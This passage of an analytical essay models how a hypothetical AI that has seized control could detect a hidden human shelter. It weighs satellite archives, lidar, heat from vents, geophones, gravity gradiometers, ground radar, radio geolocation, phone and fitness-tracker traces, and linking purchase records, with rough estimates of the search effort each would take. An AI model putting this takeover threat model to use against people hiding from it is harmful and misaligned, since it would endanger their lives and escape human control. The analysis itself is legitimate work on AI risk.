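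The people who prepared SMART's training data had planned to label many separate phases of construction, but they settled for four broad ones because the available pictures of much of the world were not good enough to tell the separate phases apart. Better software would not remove this limit. An AI may notice faint differences between pictures that a person would miss, but it cannot recover the details of a week's work if no satellite took a clear picture that week.

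The 2026 search tools mentioned earlier reduce another limitation, the need for examples of known shelters. A searcher with no confirmed shelters could start with a picture of a small mine or a military tunnel and look for similar sites. The results would include a great many quarries, but they would give the searcher an initial set of sites to check.

### The silos in the Chinese desert

In 2021, analysts outside government used commercial satellite pictures to find large fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of western China. The builders had put dome-like covers over many of the holes. These hid the work underneath but made the sites easier to recognise, because the analysts had seen similar covers at a Chinese missile training area. The covers were also evenly spaced across an almost empty landscape.

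Here a few people who had ordinary pictures and a good idea of what to look for found something that a powerful state had not announced. An AI could repeat that kind of search everywhere. But some of the silo fields had more than a hundred sites, joined by new roads and spread over hundreds of square kilometres. Once the analysts suspected one dome, they could confirm it by finding others spaced a few kilometres apart, a pattern that a single shelter would not have. China also may not have cared much about secrecy, since silos can deter an enemy only if the enemy believes they exist.

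Another weakness of this case as evidence is that the silos are known because someone found them. Nobody can count the excavations that outside analysts have looked at and passed over.

### Looking back

An AI may start looking only years after the dig, when grass covers the heap of dug-out soil and the access track has become a footpath. But if it had access to archived satellite images, it could compare the hillside before, during and after the work.

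Landsat alone offers 40 years of free pictures, according to Balaniuk and colleagues. *Smartflow* puts historical collections of satellite images at several petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), far too much for human analysts to examine in full.

The archive has gaps that no one can fill later. Before the mid-2010s, the free record consists mostly of Landsat pictures, in which the heap would cover about eight pixels. Commercial companies took sharper pictures, but only of some places and not often, and cloud is worst in some of the regions that already have few pictures. An AI in control might also obtain intelligence agencies' collections, which go back to the 1960s, but these presumably contain many more pictures of military sites such as Soviet airfields than of empty hills.

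The people who labelled construction sites for SMART typically had 35 pictures of each site, and the projects lasted about two years on average. At that rate, a six-month dig would appear in about nine pictures. Those pictures would be enough to establish that work took place and roughly when, but they might miss the afternoon when a crane lowered a generator into the hole, which would show what the dig was for.

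Removing clouds from old satellite pictures can also erase a short dig. Balaniuk and colleagues collected two years of pictures, removed the cloudy pixels and took the middle value at each point. Clouds disappear because they are rarely in the same place twice, but so does anything else present in less than about half of the clear pictures. A mine that operates for years would still show, but six months of lorries and bare soil might not. A searcher who relied on ready-made cloudless maps would miss a dig erased this way, though an AI could avoid the problem by going back to the original pictures.

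Archived satellite images therefore show much more about some shelters than others. Several archives probably hold dated images of a shelter being dug in open country in 2024, but a shelter dug in 1980 may appear as only a few grey pixels.

### Under the trees

A closed forest canopy hides the ground from ordinary cameras of any resolution, and most satellite radars detect little beneath it. But it hides a finished shelter much better than one under construction. Builders have to clear trees to bring in machines and dump enough rock to cover a football pitch, and a clearing with a road leading to it stands out more in unbroken forest than bare ground does on a stony hillside.

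Researchers have used satellite images to locate and monitor some isolated villages in the Amazon without going near them, mainly because the inhabitants clear land for houses and gardens. These communities are small and have no machinery or electricity, but they still have to clear forest to give their crops light. People living on stored food in a sealed shelter would not need gardens, so the forest could grow back over the site after the dig if enough years passed before anyone began looking.

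Even then the shape of the ground would remain. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can map it from an aircraft because some pulses pass between the leaves and reach the soil. Software then removes the trees. In the forests of Guatemala, archaeologists have used lidar to find thousands of Maya houses, roads and terraces, some of which their colleagues had walked past. If it can reveal a thousand-year-old house platform under jungle, it can also reveal a recent heap of rock two metres deep.

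Forest can still provide some cover, because aircraft had to fly over the ruins to detect them. Satellite lidar so far measures scattered spots and does not produce a continuous map at this level of detail. An AI limited to existing sensors would have only the lidar surveys people had already made, which cover some countries well and most large tropical forests poorly. Once it could build its own aircraft, it could survey the rest, so a heap under the Amazon canopy may be fairly safe until then and rather exposed afterward.

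### Mines and ordinary buildings

All of this assumes that the builders dig a new hole. An old mine already has the space, and its spoil heaps appear in even the earliest satellite images. Even some new digging there would be hard to notice. The largest mine that Balaniuk and colleagues illustrate covers 12 square kilometres, so another 0.75 hectares of rock would add less than 0.1% to its area.

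Builders can disguise the digging as work on an ordinary building. From above, the work on the Greenbrier bunker would have looked much like the construction of a hotel wing.

Satellite pictures also give limited evidence of what happens inside a building. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (Pritt and Chern, 2020) tested a system that sorted objects in sharp satellite pictures into 63 types. It was right 83 per cent of the time overall and more than 99 per cent of the time for tunnel openings, which suggests that such a system could recognise a shelter's tunnel entrance. For office buildings, it was right only 24 per cent of the time. It confused them with fire stations, places of worship, car dealerships and barns, which people also find hard to tell apart from offices.

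The result for tunnels is weak evidence that a system could find a shelter, because in this test someone had already drawn a box around each object and the system only had to name it. Many of the tunnels were also presumably on roads or railways, where a line of traffic leads to the opening. Finding one small door on a hillside would be much harder. The result for offices probably does apply to shelters, because the difficulty is that different kinds of building look the same from above.

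This problem grows as a site gets smaller. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 paper on finding hidden computing centres, Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and that there are more such buildings to check.

Old mines have a serious disadvantage as shelters because other people know about them. They appear on geological maps, in company accounts and in government registers, which an AI could use as a list of places to visit. If the list had 500,000 entries, a thousand drones each making ten visits a day could check them all in 50 days, without searching the land in between. The registers are incomplete, as the 263 unlicensed mines in Brazil show, but those mines were visible from space.

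An adapted mine is hard to find by looking for signs of construction, but a searcher that can send a drone to every known hole in the ground may find it. From the entrance, an occupied mine and an abandoned one may both look like a dark tunnel with some rubble in front, so the drone would have to go in or find some sign that people were living there.

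## Could an occupied shelter be sensed from outside?

Once plants have grown over the dug-out rock, an overhead camera can record little sign of the shelter. But the 100 people under the hill still give off heat, breathe out carbon dioxide, and run pumps and fans. Gravity is also very slightly weaker above their rooms because the rock there is hollow. Any of these signs could in principle reveal them.

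The most useful survey of sensors for this purpose, *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Abarbanel, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), is fairly old. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, wrote it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It reviews ten kinds of sensing and notes that almost every earlier report on the subject had warned there were "no silver bullets". JASON was looking for bunkers in hostile countries, so it favoured sensors that work from a distance or that an aircraft can drop in secret. An AI that controls the ground does not need secrecy, so some of the methods JASON marked down might suit it well.

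### Heat through the rock

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts. If lights, pumps, fans and cooking add as much again, the shelter produces 20 kilowatts. Suppose all of it leaves through the rock. If we treat the shelter as a single point at depth d and wait for the flow to settle, the heat coming out of each square metre of ground directly above is

q = Q/(2πd²)

Q is the total heat. In an endless block of rock, the heat would spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The open air keeps the ground surface cool, which draws heat upwards and doubles the flow at the surface, so Q is divided by 2πd² instead.

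For a shelter 20 metres down, q is about 8 watts per square metre, and for one 50 metres down it is about 1.3. Open ground loses very roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than its surroundings, so the warmest spot would be about 0.8 °C warmer than the ground around it above the shallower shelter and 0.1 °C warmer above the deeper one. The true figure at 20 metres would be lower, because the heat comes from a shelter with 950 square metres of floor rather than from a single point. If the heat is spread over the whole floor, the peak drops from 8 watts per square metre to about 5.

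This warmth also takes years to reach the surface. The delay is roughly d²/α, where α, the thermal diffusivity, measures how quickly a temperature change spreads through a material. For rock, α is about a millionth of a square metre per second, which gives a delay of 13 years for 20 metres and 80 years for 50. After that delay, the heat flow at the surface has reached about 90% of its final value. When the 100 people come out after ten years, the ground above the deeper shelter would be receiving only a quarter of its eventual 1.3 watts.

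A satellite would struggle to detect the shelter's heat. Midday sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and neighbouring patches of rock, wet grass and bare soil can differ by several degrees. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 metres wide, and the shelter at 20 metres raises the average temperature of one by about 0.1 °C. The sharpest commercial thermal satellites have pixels a few metres wide, small enough to outline a warm patch 40 metres across. A searcher could average out the weather by combining hundreds of night-time images, but dark soil and warm springs would still show up along with the shelter.

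Rock can therefore hide heat well, but it can't absorb all of the shelter's heat over ten years. If the 10,000 cubic metres of excavated space were a sphere in granite that started at 10 °C, 20 kilowatts of heat would warm the walls by about 16 °C after one year and 30 °C after ten, leaving the shelter at around 40 °C. A long, thin layout would stay cooler because it touches more rock, but the occupants would probably still have to send much of their heat out in air or water.

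### What comes out of the vent

Suppose the shelter takes in ten litres of fresh air per second for each person, or one cubic metre per second in total. If that air carries away all 20 kilowatts of heat, it leaves about 17 °C warmer than it entered. If it leaves through an opening of one square metre, the heat flow per square metre there is 2,500 times the peak flow through 20 metres of rock.

An opening this small would still raise the average temperature of a Landsat pixel only slightly, by less than 0.002 °C. It might warm a pixel 3.5 metres wide by a degree or so, which could show up on a cold, clear night if nothing blocked the view. An ordinary thermal camera on a drone flying 100 metres up would have pixels about 10 centimetres wide. The drone would find the vent easily unless trees or an overhang were in the way, and it could come back to look from another angle.

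Warm, damp air from a shelter also turns to mist in winter and melts the snow around it. *Tunnel Detection* (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980) describes how a South Korean patrol near the border with North Korea noticed in November 1974 that the vegetation changed along a straight line, and later saw steam coming out of the ground. Underneath was a North Korean tunnel, which the diggers had left so recently that a lunchbox was still warm. The tunnel was about four kilometres long, with vents to the surface at intervals.

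Even without mist, hot air bends light and makes whatever is behind it appear to shimmer. Abarbanel and colleagues calculated that someone on the ground could use this to spot a vent from several kilometres away. In their example, the observer looks through a lens six centimetres wide at a plume three kilometres away and 30 °C warmer than the air, with a hillside seven kilometres behind it. They overestimated how strongly air bends light by a factor of about three, but with the correct value, the hillside would still appear to jump by about 20 times the smallest distance the lens can resolve. The effect almost disappears from overhead because the ground is only a few metres behind the plume. A camera on a ridge could therefore detect a vent that a satellite would miss.

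Carbon dioxide is less promising from a distance. Each person breathes out about a kilogram a day, so the shelter's 100 occupants emit about 100 kilograms a day, or four kilograms an hour. The soil under a hectare of temperate forest emits roughly the same amount. A coal-fired power station that emits five million tonnes a year, enough for satellites to map its plume, produces nearly 140,000 times as much. Even a satellite that could detect a source of ten tonnes an hour, which is very small by present standards, would need to be more than 2,000 times as sensitive to detect the shelter.

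At the vent, the air would contain more than twice the normal amount of carbon dioxide, which a cheap sensor can measure. But a few hundred metres downwind, the excess would be below one part per million, far smaller than the daily swings that plants cause. A diesel generator would make the shelter more conspicuous. To supply 10 kilowatts of electricity continuously, it would burn about three litres an hour, emit twice as much carbon dioxide as the occupants and blow out much hotter exhaust. Running it for ten years would take a quarter of a million litres of fuel.

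### Listening through the ground

A geophone turns ground vibrations into an electrical signal. Pumps, fans and generators vibrate at steady frequencies that are often distinctive enough to identify the type of machine. A searcher with three or more geophones can also locate the machine.

The distance at which a geophone can detect the machine depends on the ground. For the highest frequencies of interest, around 250 vibrations a second, Abarbanel and colleagues estimated a range of 20 to 60 metres in soil and 200 to 600 metres in solid rock. Lower frequencies travel farther but locate the source less precisely.

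They also gave a formula for the strength of the signal. If a pump passes 0.01 watts of vibration into rock (my guess), the ground 100 metres away moves at about 0.2 micrometres per second. That is about 70 times the geophone's own noise at any one frequency, and the natural background in quiet hills is lower than that noise. A geophone at that distance could therefore detect the pump if it ran steadily. Machines on soft mountings would pass less vibration into the rock, and a shelter that ran its pumps for only an hour a day would produce no pump vibration the rest of the time.

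Planting geophones takes effort, so engineers have tried lasers instead. A laser vibrometer bounces a beam off a surface and measures how the surface's movement changes the beam's frequency. One company used this method to detect a tunnel-boring machine operating 50 metres underground, and to measure the vibration of an exhaust stack above some generators. But the boring machine used a megawatt, 100 times as much power as the shelter's electrical equipment. The laser's noise was 30 decibels above a geophone's in the best air, and 50 to 60 decibels above on a turbulent day. Abarbanel and colleagues concluded that aiming such a laser at bare ground was impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometre. A vent or chimney would be an easier target, but the searcher would have to find it first.

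A searcher can also make its own noise, with small explosions or vibrating machines, and record the echoes from whatever is below. This works even if everyone in the shelter is asleep. The echoes can show roughly how big a space is, though in hard rock they blur anything smaller than about 20 to 50 metres, and the shelter is only about 30 metres across. Abarbanel and colleagues rated the method "uncertain", partly because nobody can set off explosions secretly, but an AI in control would not need secrecy.

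### Stray magnetism

Electric motors and wiring produce weak magnetic fields that alternate with the current. Soil hardly weakens these fields at such low frequencies, so a shelter's protection comes mainly from its distance from the sensor, not from depth alone. The field of a typical machine falls with the cube of distance, so at one kilometre it is a thousandth of its strength at 100 metres.

Abarbanel and colleagues calculated that a commercial sensor could detect a machine with fairly weak magnetic emissions from a kilometre away by averaging its readings over 100 seconds. The calculation assumes that the sensor's own noise is the only obstacle, but lightning and disturbances in the upper atmosphere also create magnetic noise at the same frequencies. Nobody had measured how strongly the relevant machines radiate, so they proposed experiments to find out and considered the method's prospects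 uncertain.

Power lines are much easier to detect. Engineers told the JASON team that airborne magnetic sensors could map them from up to 40 kilometres away and trace cables as deep as 100 metres underground. An aircraft can therefore follow a power line to a bunker connected to the grid. The imaginary shelter generates its own power and has no such line, an important advantage over most military bunkers. If the surrounding region had lost its electricity, though, fewer machines would be running nearby to mask the shelter's own.

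### A hollow in the gravity field

Removing rock leaves less mass to pull downwards. For a compact hollow, the reduction in gravity directly above it is

Δg = GρV/d²

A hollow weakens gravity at the surface directly above it by roughly Δg = GρV/d², where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density of the missing rock, V the volume of the hollow and d its depth. For a hollow of 10,000 cubic metres in granite 50 metres down, Δg is about 70 microgal, or roughly 70 billionths of normal gravity.

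The hollow's gravity signal is measurable on the ground, where a good stationary gravimeter is precise to about 10 microgal, according to Abarbanel and colleagues. A satellite 400 kilometres up is 8,000 times as far from the hollow, so the signal there is 64 million times weaker, far too weak for any satellite to measure.

Moving a gravimeter spoils its measurements because it can't distinguish the acceleration from a bump in the road from a change in gravity. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (2026) reports a road trial in which a gravimeter based on falling atoms kept working at 100 kilometres an hour. Its repeated measurements agreed to within about 6,300 microgal, which is good progress for navigation but 90 times the shelter's signal.

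A gravity gradiometer reduces the problem by measuring gravity at two heights at once and subtracting one reading from the other, which cancels out shaking that affects both equally. *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which two clouds of rubidium atoms fall a metre apart while laser pulses track them. The researchers tested it on a road between two tall buildings, above a utility tunnel two metres wide and two metres high, measuring every half metre along an 8.5-metre line. The tunnel's signal was eight times the noise. They estimated that its centre was about 1.9 metres down, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 4.2 metres.

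Gradiometers measure how gravity changes with height, in units called eötvös. One eötvös is a tenth of a microgal per metre. The small tunnel should have produced a signal of about 150 eötvös. The shelter is far larger, but 50 metres deep it would produce only 28, because this signal shrinks with the cube of depth. After ten minutes of measurement, the instrument's random error was 20 eötvös. Reducing the error to a fifth of the shelter's signal would take nearly two hours at each point, if nothing drifted.

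In a later trial, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues mounted a gradiometer in a minivan (*Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, 2025). They drove it into a small wood behind their institute in Wuhan, where they had noticed an underground entrance and suspected an air-raid tunnel. An ordinary gravimeter had already shown a dip of 150 microgal. The gradiometer showed two dips side by side, and the team found a room and a water tank when the building's managers let them in. They had estimated the depth of the water correctly to within a few centimetres.

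This is impressive for checking a suspicious site, but the roofs of both chambers were less than a metre below the surface. Levelling the instrument took up to five minutes at some points, and a gentle breeze often rocked the van enough to interrupt the measurements. *Project TAIPAN* (Veryaskin, 2024) reports that a smaller gradiometer, which doesn't use falling atoms, also performed well at a known gravity anomaly in the Australian outback. In all three gradiometer trials, the team had some idea of what was there before measuring, so the trials provide little evidence about false alarms. Caves, pockets of weathered rock and buried stream beds could all look like a shelter.

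### Radar into the soil

Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the ground and times the echoes. An air-filled tunnel reflects them strongly, and its roof looks like an arch in the radar image. Researchers rarely have access to a secret tunnel for testing, so for *Unsupervised detection of underground tunnels in ground-penetrating radar using depth-restricted reconstruction scoring*, Junaid, Khan and Ahmed (2026) had three tunnels dug by hand on farmland in Islamabad, each of which took three people about a week.

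Researchers surveyed the main site with radar before and after digging, and trained a neural network only on the images from before. The network learned to reproduce images of normal ground, so anything it reproduced badly was suspicious. The radar crossed the first tunnel 29 times, and the network flagged it every time. That tunnel's roof was 0.9 to 1.4 metres down. Neither of the other two tunnels, whose roofs were about 1.5 and 2 metres down, appeared clearly in the radar images.

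An AI could improve the software, but the radar's depth would still be limited because moist soil absorbs the pulses. Lower frequencies go deeper but blur small objects, and radar penetrates very dry rock or ice more deeply than farmland. In soil like Islamabad's, the radar would detect a buried pipe or a shallow entrance passage much more easily than a shelter 20 metres down.

Water also causes false alarms. The network wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of pictures of normal ground on a plot with soil similar to the first plot's, but 9.3 per cent on an irrigated plot. Resetting the alarm threshold with a short survey of the irrigated plot reduced its rate to 4.2 per cent. At the main site, the network raised about 43 separate false alarms per kilometre, though this estimate is based on only 115 metres of normal ground.

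Much longer radio waves can reach deeper. Abarbanel and colleagues heard about tests that detected a mine tunnel 25 metres down in Alaska and a particle accelerator tunnel more than 55 metres down in Texas. The testers already knew about both tunnels. The method needed detectors a few metres apart over the whole area, worked poorly where there was groundwater and was easy to block. The team rated a closely related method, mapping how well the ground conducts electricity, as "not promising".

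### Ground that sinks

Soil above a new tunnel slowly settles, and satellites can detect this from orbit. Comparing two SAR passes, as described earlier, can also measure how far the ground has sunk, using the timing of the radar waves. Abarbanel and colleagues cite a tunnel 4.25 metres wide, about 13 metres down in English clay. The ground above it had sunk 2.2 centimetres after 23 days and 8 centimetres after 504 days. The radar they considered uses waves three centimetres long, so it should detect movements of this size.

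Settlement continues for months after digging stops, so a searcher could detect it even if clouds had hidden the work. It also covers a larger area than a vent, typically five to ten times the width of the tunnel. But the examples come from soil and clay, and a well-built shelter in hard rock might not move the surface measurably. Farming, frost and groundwater also raise and lower the ground. The imaginary shelter's builders finished before the takeover, so most of the sinking would be over, and the AI would need archived radar images from the months when the ground was sinking.

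### The tunnels under the Korean border

The one long, serious trial of all these methods has been the search for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarised zone, a strip about four kilometres wide along the border. South Korean and American forces began the search in 1974, with hundreds of people and full access to the southern side, and had found four tunnels by 1990.

The first tunnel was the shallow one with the steam. The second was in granite, 50 to 100 metres down, and steam and vegetation did not help locate it. According to Vesecky and colleagues, soldiers had felt tremors there since November 1973. Defectors and aerial photographs gave a rough location, and scientists narrowed it by comparing the noise of blasting and drilling at several places. Engineers then planned 69 boreholes along a 225-metre strip. They had drilled 44 when 6,000 litres of drilling fluid suddenly drained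 into the tunnel.

In 1978, an apparently accidental underground explosion revealed the third tunnel's existence, but engineers still needed three months of digging and drilling to find its exact location.

Both deep tunnels were noisy because people were still blasting through rock. The listeners had to separate those blasts from several thousand other explosions a month, including those from artillery practice, construction and mining. Abarbanel and colleagues add that the North Koreans used artillery to cover the sound. People living quietly in a finished shelter would make far less noise, but the searcher might also face less background noise from guns and quarries.

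In 1999, Abarbanel and colleagues judged that defectors had been the most important source of information about the tunnels, followed by North Korean mistakes and luck. Sensors and drills mainly pinpointed tunnels that people had already told the searchers about. Abarbanel and colleagues concluded that underground structures are very hard to find even with access to the ground, especially below 30 metres.

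Defectors said that North Korea had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. If this is true and includes the four that were discovered, each tunnel had a yearly discovery risk of about 2.5 per cent between 1974 and 1990. At that rate, a shelter would have a 47 per cent chance of staying hidden for thirty years. The estimate is shaky because nobody has confirmed that there were a dozen tunnels. The searchers also knew which border to watch, and a tunnel several kilometres long is easier to hit when drilling than a single set of rooms. On the other hand, they paid thousands of dollars for each borehole and had no fleet of machines to do the work.

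### From a continent to a hillside

To show which sensors could search widely, the table estimates the effort each method would take to cover one square kilometre of hills, the size of the tiles in the earlier false-alarm example. I took the geophone spacing from Abarbanel and colleagues, the radar's false alarms from Junaid and colleagues, and the gradiometer's sensitivity from Stray and colleagues. The rest is my own rough arithmetic.

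| Method | Effort for one square kilometre | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera on a drone | 10 km of flight | A warm vent in open view |
| Geophones in rock, 800 m apart | About 2 sensors | Pumps and fans while they run |
| Geophones in soil, 80 m apart | About 150 sensors | Pumps and fans while they run |
| Ground-penetrating radar, lines 10 m apart | 100 km of survey, with about 4,300 false alarms | A pipe or passage within a metre or two of the surface |
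| Gravity gradiometer, points 25 m apart | 1,600 stops of two hours | The hollow itself, down to about 50 m |
| Boreholes, 30 m apart | About 1,100 holes | The hollow itself, if the holes are deep enough |

Thermal drones are the best of these for a wide search. A thousand of them, each flying 300 kilometres a day, could cover the roughly 150,000 flagged tiles from the earlier example in five days. One gradiometer would need more than four months for a single tile and about 55,000 years for all of them.

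Geophones are a less obvious way to detect an occupied shelter. The JASON team treated them as sensors to drop near a known bunker, but an AI with its own factories could plant them everywhere. Covering all the world's land would take about 230 million geophones spaced 800 metres apart. Areas with thick soil over the rock would need many more, and they would all need maintenance. Only a field searcher could attempt this, and it would still have to distinguish a shelter's pump from its own machinery.

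Gravity measurements could also become a way to search for shelters. Stray and colleagues expected practical instruments to become 10 to 100 times more sensitive within five to ten years. With a hundredfold improvement, each reading for the shelter would take about a second, and most of the survey time would be spent moving and leveling the instrument, which took 75 seconds in their trial. A million such instruments could then cover the Earth's land in about seven months. They would find an enormous number of natural hollows, but drills could check them, starting with those that also had a warm vent or a steady hum.

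A desk searcher has none of these machines. With existing satellites, it could look for sinking ground and perhaps a few unusually warm vents, but would have little chance of sensing 100 people under 50 metres of granite. Human inspectors have similar trouble finding hidden data centres, even though these give off far more heat than the shelter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track AI chips from the factory onwards, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect. A desk searcher would also do better to follow what people bought, said and wrote down than to look for their body heat.

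## Would signals, records or builders give it away?

Fifty metres of granite hides body heat well, and the 100 people can choose never to use a radio. They have much less control over the records other people made during the building work, such as an invoice in a supplier's accounts or a lorry driver's message to his wife.

### Locating a radio

Signals intelligence is information drawn from intercepted radio, telephone and data traffic. It includes who sent a message and from where, so a searcher can learn something from a transmission it can't decode.

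If three satellites pick up a radio signal from a shelter, they can locate the transmitter by comparing when the signal reached each of them. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the signal reaches the first satellite 100 microseconds before the second, the transmitter must be 30 kilometres closer to the first. The places on the ground where this is true form a curve. The third satellite adds another curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross.

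Frequency also helps. A satellite receives a slightly higher frequency as it approaches a transmitter and a lower one as it moves away, just as a siren drops in pitch when it passes. The shift is

Δf = f(v/c)cos θ

Here f is the transmitted frequency, v the satellite's speed, c the speed of light, and θ the angle between the satellite's direction of travel and the direction to the transmitter. For a hand-held radio at 400 megahertz and a satellite moving at 7.5 kilometres per second, the shift can reach 10,000 hertz. *On the Ground and in the Sky* (2023), a tutorial on finding positions by radio, explains that the shift is largest when the satellite is low in the sky and close to zero when it is overhead. Even one satellite can estimate a transmitter's position from how the shift changes during a pass, if the transmitter stays on.

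HawkEye 360, an American company that sells signals intelligence to governments, has more than 30 satellites in orbit, flying in groups of three. It claims that they cover frequencies from 30 megahertz to 18 gigahertz, a range that includes those used by walkie-talkies, mobile phones and satellite phones, and that they can revisit anywhere in the world in less than 45 minutes. Via Satellite's *HawkEye 360 Files to Go Public, Reports $99M in Revenue in 2025* (2026) adds that the company has sensors on the ground and in aircraft. Shortwave radios mostly transmit below 30 megahertz, but listening stations on the ground have located them since the Second World War.

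The company says competitors would need years to match its accuracy, but it gives no figure. A rough estimate is possible if two satellites are 100 kilometres apart, 1,000 kilometres from the transmitter, and measure the difference in the signal's arrival time to within a tenth of a microsecond. The signal travels 30 metres in that time. Because the transmitter is ten times as far from the satellites as they are from each other, the error in its position is about 300 metres. Errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits add to this.

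A much less accurate fix would still be enough. If the error were three kilometres, the searcher would have to check about 28 square kilometres, which one of the thermal drones from the last section could fly over in a day.

Faint signals are harder to locate. The usual method reduces each satellite's recording to a few measurements, such as arrival time and frequency, then finds the position that best fits them. According to *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026), this loses accuracy and sensitivity, and a method that analyzes the full recordings in a single calculation can do better with weak or brief signals. Its experiments used a single satellite to look for jammers, devices that drown out satellite navigation. *Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit* (2026) describes a method meant to do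 the same with less computing.

Jammers are fairly easy to detect because they tend to stay on for a long time, but a message from the shelter might last only a minute. If a group of satellites passes over every 45 minutes and can pick up signals from the area for ten minutes each time, a one-minute message has about a 24 per cent chance of overlapping with a pass. Someone who sent one a month would have about a 97 per cent chance of being detected at least once in a year. This assumes that the satellites record every frequency on every pass, which they may not do today.

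An overheard message also has to stand out. Before a takeover, millions of people are talking by radio at any moment, so one more transmission from the hills would attract little attention. Afterwards, so few people might be left on the radio that any human voice would be worth investigating.

The occupants can avoid all this by listening without transmitting, since an ordinary receiver gives off very little. They would get some news of the outside world but could not ask anyone whether it was safe to come out.

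### Phones and fitness trackers

A mobile phone exchanges signals with nearby masts even when nobody is making a call, so its operator always knows roughly where it is. One mast in empty hills may serve an area tens of kilometres across, but the network also times the signal to estimate the phone's distance from the mast, in steps of about 550 metres on the oldest digital networks and 78 metres on 4G. Measurements from several masts can be combined to find the phone's position. Many apps also collect its satellite-navigation position, which is usually accurate to within a few metres.

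Fifty metres of rock would stop a phone's signal, and the occupants may not have brought phones. The builders' phones are a more serious danger. Some of them probably travelled to the same hillside every working day for six months and then never returned. A searcher with the phone operators' archives could look for that pattern in places where hardly anyone lives, though the search would also find forestry crews, quarries and occasionally a film set.

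People carry such devices even where they have good reason not to. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of the routes its users had run and cycled. The map didn't include names, but two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed military bases. Individual routes were hard to pick out among the thousands in cities, but in the deserts of Syria and Afghanistan almost the only people with fitness trackers were foreign soldiers, and their jogging circuits traced the layout of their camps.

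Fitness apps continued to reveal sensitive locations after the publicity. In July 2018 journalists used another fitness service, Polar, to find the names and homes of thousands of people who exercised at military and intelligence sites. In 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde followed the movements of the American, French and Russian presidents through their bodyguards' Strava accounts. Since even some presidential bodyguards failed to keep their trackers switched off, a crew of fifty builders would probably fail too.

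Thinly populated land may be safer from satellites, but the Strava map also shows that builders' phones and trackers are easier to spot there, because there are fewer other signals around them.

### Blank squares on a map

Switching everything off, or deleting the data later, can itself leave a clue. In 2020 reporters at BuzzFeed News were looking for detention camps in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government was holding large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. They noticed that Baidu, a Chinese map service, showed blank grey squares over camps they already knew about. They then checked the blank squares near towns and roads against satellite pictures from other companies, and identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017.

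Baidu had also blanked out military bases, power stations and some industrial sites, so most of the blank squares did not hide a camp. But they narrowed a region three times the size of France to a list of places to check. The reporters could check those places only because other sources still had images of them.

Deleting a shelter from official records can make it easier to find. If a friendly official removes the plot from the land register, the tax office may still have it, and so may last year's backup of the register. A searcher that compares the copies will find a short list of plots that someone deleted.

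The occupants can also leave gaps in phone and bank records. If 100 people from different towns enter the shelter a month before the takeover, their phones go silent within a few weeks of each other and their bank accounts become inactive. There are many innocent explanations for one person going silent, but fewer for a whole group who had been calling each other for years. A takeover that killed most of humanity would make these gaps harder to notice, because nearly every phone would go silent, but people who went in early would still stand out in the records from before.

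### One shelter's paperwork

The table lists the records that the imaginary shelter's builders would normally create. The amounts of rock and fuel come from the earlier sections. The food estimate is based on 0.6 kilograms of dry food per person per day, and the cost estimate is based on the Greenbrier bunker's cost per square foot. The government spent $14 million on that bunker, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a shelter of 10,000 square feet would have cost about $1.2 million around 1960, or well over $10 million in today's money.

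| What the builders need | How much | Who probably has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A few hectares | Seller, land registry, tax office |
| Permission to dig | One or two applications | Planning office, mining inspectors |
| Excavation | 10,000 cubic metres of rock | Contractor, haulage firm, explosives dealer |
| Pumps, fans, air filters | A few dozen machines | Manufacturers, customs, insurers |
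| Food | About 220 tonnes | Wholesaler, delivery firm |
| Diesel, if they use it | 250,000 litres | Fuel dealer, tax office |
| Money | Over $10 million | Banks |

None of this is strange by itself. A supermarket chain buys 220 tonnes of food without anyone noticing, and a farmer may store a lot of diesel. One small company buying all of it looks odd, but someone has to combine the records to notice.

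### Putting the records together

Record linkage means working out which entries in different databases refer to the same person or company. Two Canadian government statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, set out the standard mathematics in 1969. For each detail, such as a surname, they compared how often it matches when two entries belong to the same person with how often it matches by chance.

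Suppose a land register and a food wholesaler's customer list each contain the same million people. Only a million of the trillion possible pairs of entries are correct, so the odds against a random pair are about a million to one. If two entries share a surname that one person in 100 has, the odds of a match rise 95-fold, because correct pairs agree on the surname 95 per cent of the time, allowing for typing errors and marriages. A shared date of birth, which occurs by chance in about one pair in 22,000, multiplies the odds by about another 21,000, making them two to one in favour of a match. If both entries also give the same small town, where one person in 1,000 lives, a match is nearly certain.

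So three ordinary details are enough to connect a plot of land with an order for dried food. If one person owns the land and another person's company buys the food, the searcher must first link the two people through a shared address, a bank transfer or years of phone calls. An AI would be good at this, although every extra step adds another chance of error.

Once the AI has linked the records, it can look for the combination. Suppose the world has 100 million companies and 1,000 of them have secretly built a shelter. All the figures below are invented.

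| What the company bought | Companies with a shelter | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Land in thinly populated hills | 80% | 1% |
| Excavation work | 90% | 2% |
| Industrial pumps and air filters | 90% | 1% |
| Many tonnes of long-lasting food | 90% | 0.1% |

Even a search for the best single clue, the food, would find about 100,000 companies without a shelter along with 900 that have one. But if the purchases were independent of each other, a search for all four would find 583 companies with a shelter and, most likely, no others.

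The four purchases are not independent, because mining camps, ski resorts and polar research stations have good reasons to make all of them. If one ordinary company in 10,000 also buys all four, the search produces 10,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 18 is correct. That is far better than the one in 167 from the earlier satellite search, and a thousand drones, each making ten visits a day, could check the whole list in little more than a day.

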